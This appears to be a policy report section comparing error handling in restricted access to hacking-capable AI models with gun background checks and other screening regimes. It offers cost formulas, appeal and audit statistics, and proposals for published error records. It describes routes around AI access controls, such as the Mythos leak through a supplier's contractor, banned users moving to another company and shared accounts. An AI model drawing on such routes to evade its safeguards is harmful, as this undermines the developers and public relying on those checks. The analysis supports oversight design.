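Whether access opens on a set date or when a condition is met, someone has to decide on each applicant, model or order, and some of those decisions will be wrong. The systems described earlier handle these mistakes very differently.

| What is restricted | If time runs out | Data checked | Main false negative | Main false positive | Appeal | Withdrawal after approval | Errors published |
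|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with Claude Mythos | Applicant keeps waiting | Identity, employer, security work | Outsider using a supplier's access | Honest new firm | Reapply after seven days | At Anthropic's discretion | No |
| Hacking with OpenAI's Daybreak | Applicant keeps waiting | Identity document, account security, purpose | Verified user with bad intentions | Researcher who fails the identity check | No override, sometimes another attempt | Yes, even for a lapsed plan | One fault, without numbers |
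| Biology with OpenAI's models | Applicant keeps waiting | Institution, purpose, internal controls | Trained scientist with bad intentions | Small laboratory without compliance staff | Possible access later | At OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Covered frontier models | Developer may release | Classified hacking test | Model under the threshold or never submitted | Model wrongly designated | None in the order | None in the order, but export controls are possible | No |
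| Synthetic DNA | No time limit set yet | DNA sequence, customer | Disguised order | Harmless order that resembles a pathogen | Customer explains the order | Impractical after delivery | Seldom |
| Gun from a US dealer | Dealer may sell | Name search of three databases | Buyer whose conviction is missing | Buyer mistaken for someone else | Yes, with reasons | ATF has to recover the gun | Many of them |
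| Gun in a state with a waiting period | Wait ends, sale may go ahead | None for the wait itself | Patient attacker | Buyer who needs protection now | Exemptions only | None | Researchers' estimates |
| First trial of a drug | Trial may begin | Laboratory and animal results | Harmful drug | Safe drug put on hold | Company answers the FDA's concerns | FDA can stop the trial | Side effects go to the FDA |
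| Large merger | Companies may close the deal | Companies' own documents | Harmful deal | Harmless deal delayed or challenged | Agency needs a court to block it | Lawsuit to undo it | Counts of inquiries, lawsuits and late filings |
| Sensitive export | Exporter keeps waiting | Goods, buyer, other departments' views | Goods resold to an adversary | Harmless sale lost to delay | None while the decision is pending | Penalties, but no recall | Processing times and penalties |
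| Dangerous pathogens | Scientist gets no access | Fingerprints, criminal records | Dangerous scientist with a clean record | Honest scientist refused | In writing | At any time | Counts of refusals, losses and releases |

Anthropic and OpenAI can revoke access more easily than almost anyone else in the table. They can close an account in minutes, while ATF has to find the buyer and collect the gun. But the two companies' appeals processes are among the weakest, which is odd because a company that can revoke access so quickly risks less by approving a doubtful applicant.

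### When to let an undecided applicant through

The cost comparison between default-allow and default-deny also works when the alternative to allowing is a refusal, not just a longer wait. Let $p$ be the chance that the applicant is dangerous, $L$ the loss if a dangerous applicant gets through, and $C$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. Allowing is then cheaper when $pL < (1-p)C$, or

$$\frac{L}{C} < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

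The right-hand side is the odds that the applicant is harmless.

*Delayed NICS Transfers & the Fallacy of the “Charleston Loophole”*, from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, reports that 12% of the firearm checks that ran past three business days between October 2013 and November 2015 ended in a denial. Using that as an estimate of $p$ puts the limit at about 7.3, so letting the sale go ahead does less expected harm than refusing it only if a wrongful sale does less than 7.3 times the damage of a wrongful refusal. If $p$ is 1%, the limit is 99.

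$L$ is an average over all barred buyers, most of whom presumably never shoot anyone. Suppose one wrongful sale in 1,000 leads to a death and the others do no harm. At 12%, the default is right only if about 7,300 wrongful refusals are worse than one death. At 1%, that number rises to 99,000, and many more people would accept the default.

So a lot depends on $p$, which the two sides of the gun debate calculate differently. Everytown Research, part of a gun-control group, found that 5.3% of the late checks that the FBI resolved within 90 days in 2015–2019 had resulted in illegal sales. NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, divided the 6,004 sales that the FBI referred to ATF in 2017 by all 310,232 late checks and got 1.9%. The same calculation for 2019 uses NSSF's count of 2,898 referrals and the 261,312 late checks that Giffords reported. The rows for 2025 use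 the FBI figures from the section on background checks.

| What is counted | Share | Limit on $L/C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Denials among late checks, 2013–2015 | 12% | 7.3 |
| Illegal sales among resolved late checks, 2015–2019 | 5.3% | 18 |
| Illegal sales among all late checks, 2017 | 1.9% | 51 |
| Illegal sales among all late checks, 2019 | 1.1% | 89 |
| Illegal sales among resolved late checks, 2025 | 3.3% | 29 |
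| Illegal sales among all late checks, 2025 | 0.9% | 115 |

Much of the spread comes from checks the FBI never finishes. Everytown leaves them out, which is fair only if they would have had similar results to the finished ones. NRA-ILA in effect counts all of them as harmless, which makes 1.9% a minimum.

The 12% figure measures something different, because it includes buyers who never got the gun. That makes it closer to the right input for the formula, since the decision comes before anyone knows whether the sale will happen. But the fact sheet isn't a strong source, because it also gives an implausible 54% denial rate for delays resolved within three business days. The FBI handles about 8 million checks a year and delays roughly a tenth of them, so a 54% rate would mean more than 300,000 denials a year, when the actual number is about 100,000.

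The same fact sheet states that 0.7% of delayed checks in 2019 were never resolved, while Everytown Research finds that only about a quarter of late checks reach an answer within 90 days. NSSF probably divided by the number of all checks instead of delayed ones. That year's total was 28.4 million, and 0.7% of it is about 199,000, or three-quarters of the late checks, which agrees with Everytown's finding.

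All six rows have a further problem, because the law bars many people who aren't dangerous. According to Security Magazine, a 2004 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that ATF agents didn't see most of the barred buyers who got guns as dangerous. If a quarter of barred buyers are dangerous, the 12% falls to 3% and the limit rises from 7.3 to 32.

A House bill from 2025 would replace some of this guesswork with counts. According to congress.wiki's *Default Proceed Sale Transparency Act*, dealers would have to report each default sale to the FBI within 24 hours, and the FBI would prioritize those checks and keep the records until they were complete. The FBI and ATF would publish yearly figures. The summary lists the main drawbacks as extra work for dealers and agencies and less privacy for buyers.

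### Checking longer, allowing less and undoing mistakes

The formula assumes that the reviewer must allow or refuse now, completely and permanently. Each of these assumptions can be relaxed, and the effect is easiest to see at the threshold where allowing and refusing are equally bad.

A reviewer can keep checking. Say that more time settles the case correctly with probability $s$ and costs a harmless applicant $w$. The expected cost is $(1-p)w$ for the wait, plus $(1-s)(1-p)C$ for cases that remain unsettled. This is less than the cost of deciding now when

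$$w < sC.$$

If the FBI resolves only a quarter of late checks, an extra wait is worthwhile only if it harms a lawful buyer less than a quarter as much as a wrongful refusal would. A wait of a few days probably meets that condition, but one of several months may not. An AI company that can settle most doubtful applications by phoning applicants' employers has much more reason to keep checking.

It can also allow part of what the applicant wants. If partial access exposes a share $a$ of the loss $L$ and leaves a harmless user with a share $b$ of the cost $C$, it is better than both full access and refusal when

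$$a + b < 1.$$

Unlike a gun dealer, an AI company can grant partial access. It can offer code review without exploit writing, which might expose a tenth of the harm and leave an honest tester with half the inconvenience. These fractions add up to 0.6, so the lower access level is the best of the three choices. It would be a poor choice for a tester who needs only exploits, because $b$, the share of inconvenience that remains, would be close to 1.

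Finally, either mistake can be partly undone. If monitoring and withdrawal prevent a share $r$ of the loss, and appeals remove a share $v$ of the cost of wrongful refusals, the condition for allowing becomes

$$\frac{L}{C} < \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{1-v}{1-r}.$$

With $p$ at 12%, monitoring that prevents half the loss doubles the limit to 14.7. An appeals process that halves the harm from refusals brings it back to 7.3. Good monitoring therefore makes it more acceptable to admit doubtful applicants, while good appeals make it more acceptable to refuse them. The AI companies refuse by default but, as far as outsiders can tell, have invested mainly in monitoring.

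Monitoring helps more when the response is fast. The 2004 inspector general's report found that ATF sometimes took up to a year to recover a gun, though a later report found marked improvement. An AI company can act the same day, but if the user already has a working exploit by then, $r$ may be close to zero.

### How far the comparison with guns holds

The FBI and the AI companies both judge applicants from incomplete data, without being able to see their intentions, while honest applicants wait. Critics and supporters of gun control agree that the FBI's data is incomplete. NSSF's *FixNICS Campaign* (2025) states that a check is "only as good as the records in the database", and Giffords' *NICS & Reporting Procedures* says that some states are far worse than others at sending records.

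The FBI has records to search when it checks a gun buyer, and when a check fails, it is typically because a court forgot to send in a conviction. AI misuse may never lead to a conviction, and there is no national record of it. A person whom Anthropic bans for building ransomware can therefore apply to OpenAI the next day, and OpenAI may have no way to find out about the ban.

The companies could create a shared list of banned users, but they ban people on their own judgement, often with help from automated systems, so one company's false positive would lead all of them to refuse that person. The gun databases mostly avoid this problem because a felony conviction follows a court case in which the defendant could answer the charge. The list would be safer if it included only confirmed serious misuse, and if the companies told people they were on it and let them challenge their entries.

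An AI account is also easier to share than a gun, because several people can use the same account or key at once. A straw purchaser can pass on a gun, but only one person can fire it at a time. In the Mythos leak, one member of the unauthorised group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). A criminal record check might not have predicted that contractor's involvement.

The largest difference is probably in $L$. A gun buyer can kill many people, but a working attack on common software can reach thousands of organisations. An average based on past incidents can then be badly wrong. Suppose that one dangerous user in 1,000 does 100,000 times as much harm as the rest. The true average is about 100 times what an ordinary incident suggests, yet the chance that a record of 500 incidents includes none of the extreme ones is

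$$0.999^{500} \approx 61\%.$$

An AI company with a clean record and a few hundred known cases of misuse could therefore greatly underestimate the harm from giving the wrong person access.

Toh and Jain's three-level plan is closer to staged drug approval than to a gun check, because access widens only when the developer supplies new evidence. Toner's objection to treating AI like nuclear material also counts against the gun comparison, because someone refused access to an AI model may soon be able to download a similar one.

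In the opinion piece *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) argues that a company isn't ready to use a hacking model just because the vendor has given it access, and that it needs its own guardrails. Similarly, a gun buyer who passes a background check won't necessarily lock the gun away from his children.

Toner has a strong argument against relying on access checks for years, but a check with few errors can still be useful for months. The gun system shows how to count errors in such a check, though it is a poor guide to setting deadlines.

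### What a useful error record contains

Every year, the Justice Department must tell Congress how many gun buyers the FBI refused and what happened to them. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) covers 116,587 denials in 2023. Buyers challenged 22,615 denials. The FBI reversed 6,263 of these, upheld 12,406 and had not resolved 3,946 by the end of the year. The reversals equal 5.4% of the year's denials, twice Krouse's estimate for 1998 to 2018, though some challenges may concern denials from earlier years.

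The report also gives the cause of each reversal, which the FBI needs to know to decide where to spend its money. In 1,981 cases, the buyer wasn't the person in the record. Another 1,414 reversals came from incomplete state records and 1,050 from entries in the FBI's own list of barred people, more than half of which were invalid. Examiners' wrong decisions caused only 571. Better training for examiners could therefore prevent fewer than one in ten of these mistakes, while fingerprints and complete court records could prevent many more.

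A change to the appeals system broke the FBI's counting tool, so the FBI couldn't report how many correction notices it had sent to police after reversing denials. The number is important because police had received the names of buyers who had done nothing wrong. The FBI admitted the problem, so Congress at least knows the number is missing. The FBI said it had fixed the tool by May 2024.

Appeals reveal only wrongful denials, because people who are wrongly approved have no reason to complain. To find wrongful approvals, a reviewer has to recheck past approvals. Federal Register (2004) describes how FBI auditors did this by reviewing a sample of "proceed", "denied" and "open" decisions. If they found a wrongful approval, they asked ATF to recover the gun, and the FBI could retrain its staff. An AI company could have a second team review 200 random approvals every quarter without knowing what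 the first team decided. If the second team would have refused 10 of them, the company would have evidence of a problem before an attack happened.

For restricted AI access, a useful record would have six entries:

| Entry | FBI on gun buyers | AI companies on restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Published | Not published |
| Refusals | Published, with reasons | Not published |
| Decision times | Number of checks past three business days | Anthropic's targets, but no results |
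| Reversals | Published | Not published |
| Misuse by approved users | Sales to barred buyers, not later crimes | No counts |
| Cause of each failure | Published for reversed denials | Occasional statements |

The entries are most useful together. A low refusal rate could mean that the applicants are honest or that the check is weak, and the misuse count would help tell which. Decision times should include applications that are still open, or a company could improve its average by ignoring difficult ones. Each figure should cover only one access level, because a wrongful approval for writing exploits is much more serious than one for analysing malware.

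### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic does publish error figures for ordinary accounts. When it launched its Transparency Hub, Anthropic chose to report bans, appeals and successful appeals, along with reports about child abuse material and government requests for data. It has since published figures for both halves of 2025, before its verification programme for Mythos began:

| 2025 | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
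|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Anthropic overturned about 3% of appealed bans in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), almost the same share as in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). The FBI reversed 28% of challenged denials in 2023. Anthropic's decisions may be more accurate, its reviewers may reject more good appeals, or many banned users may appeal with weak cases. The published figures don't include causes or decision times, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

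They don't give the number of wrongful bans either. If users who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, about 47,000 bans in the second half of 2025 were wrong. If none of them had a good case, the number could be as low as 1,700.

European law requires more detail for some features of Claude. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies standard templates that the company must fill in with numbers and explanations. A similar template for restricted access would let outsiders compare Anthropic with OpenAI, provided both had to define a refusal the same way.

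OpenAI publishes rules for Daybreak but no such totals, so outsiders have to rely on anecdotes. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and then being told that OpenAI couldn't verify the account or that it was ineligible. The researcher followed the page's instructions to try again and failed four or five times. A support employee replied that the programme "does not support retries or appeals" and that staff couldn't explain the result.

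Anthropic had verified the same researcher at once, and OpenAI had approved a colleague after a few tries on different devices. The researcher suspected that the problem came from an earlier application, sent by mistake through the form for organisations. That would be a record error, but the researcher had no way to check, and the account is unconfirmed. OpenAI's later instructions allow another attempt if the verification page offers one.

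In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports losing access a day after the welcome email, and others describe the same problem. OpenAI later apologised for a verification fault that may have been the cause. It didn't publish the number of accounts affected, which would have helped users see whether their cases were isolated.

Users can't appeal a refusal they don't know about. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic would notify people when it rejected their requests or sent them to a weaker model over national security concerns. Without such a notice, a programmer may conclude that the model is bad at the task and not complain, so counts based on complaints would miss the wrongful refusal.

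### Reasons to keep errors secret

Privacy is a good reason to withhold names, but not totals. The FBI publishes how many people it checks and refuses, even though it must destroy approved buyers' details within 24 hours. The limit was previously 90 days, according to the Federal Register, and the shorter one leaves auditors little time to recheck approvals. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, which gives reviewers more time, but they would still have to choose their sample before the data is deleted.

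Reporting on small groups needs more care. Anthropic's highest access level allows an organisation up to 25 approved users, so a report of one expulsion from a power company in a small country could identify the person. Anthropic could combine figures from several quarters or report a range, such as "fewer than five".

Security is a better reason to withhold details of how a check fails than to withhold summary statistics. An attacker who learns that a certain kind of document gets past Persona will use one, but he gains almost nothing from learning that OpenAI reversed 8% of its refusals or took nine days over a typical application. OpenAI could publish the number of false negatives immediately and their cause once it has fixed the weakness, as software companies do with security flaws.

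Secrecy also delays warnings to people who could be affected. The public learned about the Mythos leak from journalists, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), by California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), cites a Reuters report when describing it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to investigate before announcing the leak, but other companies that share its suppliers could have used an early private warning.

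Companies can still give an independent auditor details that are too sensitive to publish. Those that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors, who could inspect a random sample of approvals and refusals and check the published totals. The auditors would also need to trace suspected misuse back to the accounts involved, because the error record won't include false negatives that the company never noticed.
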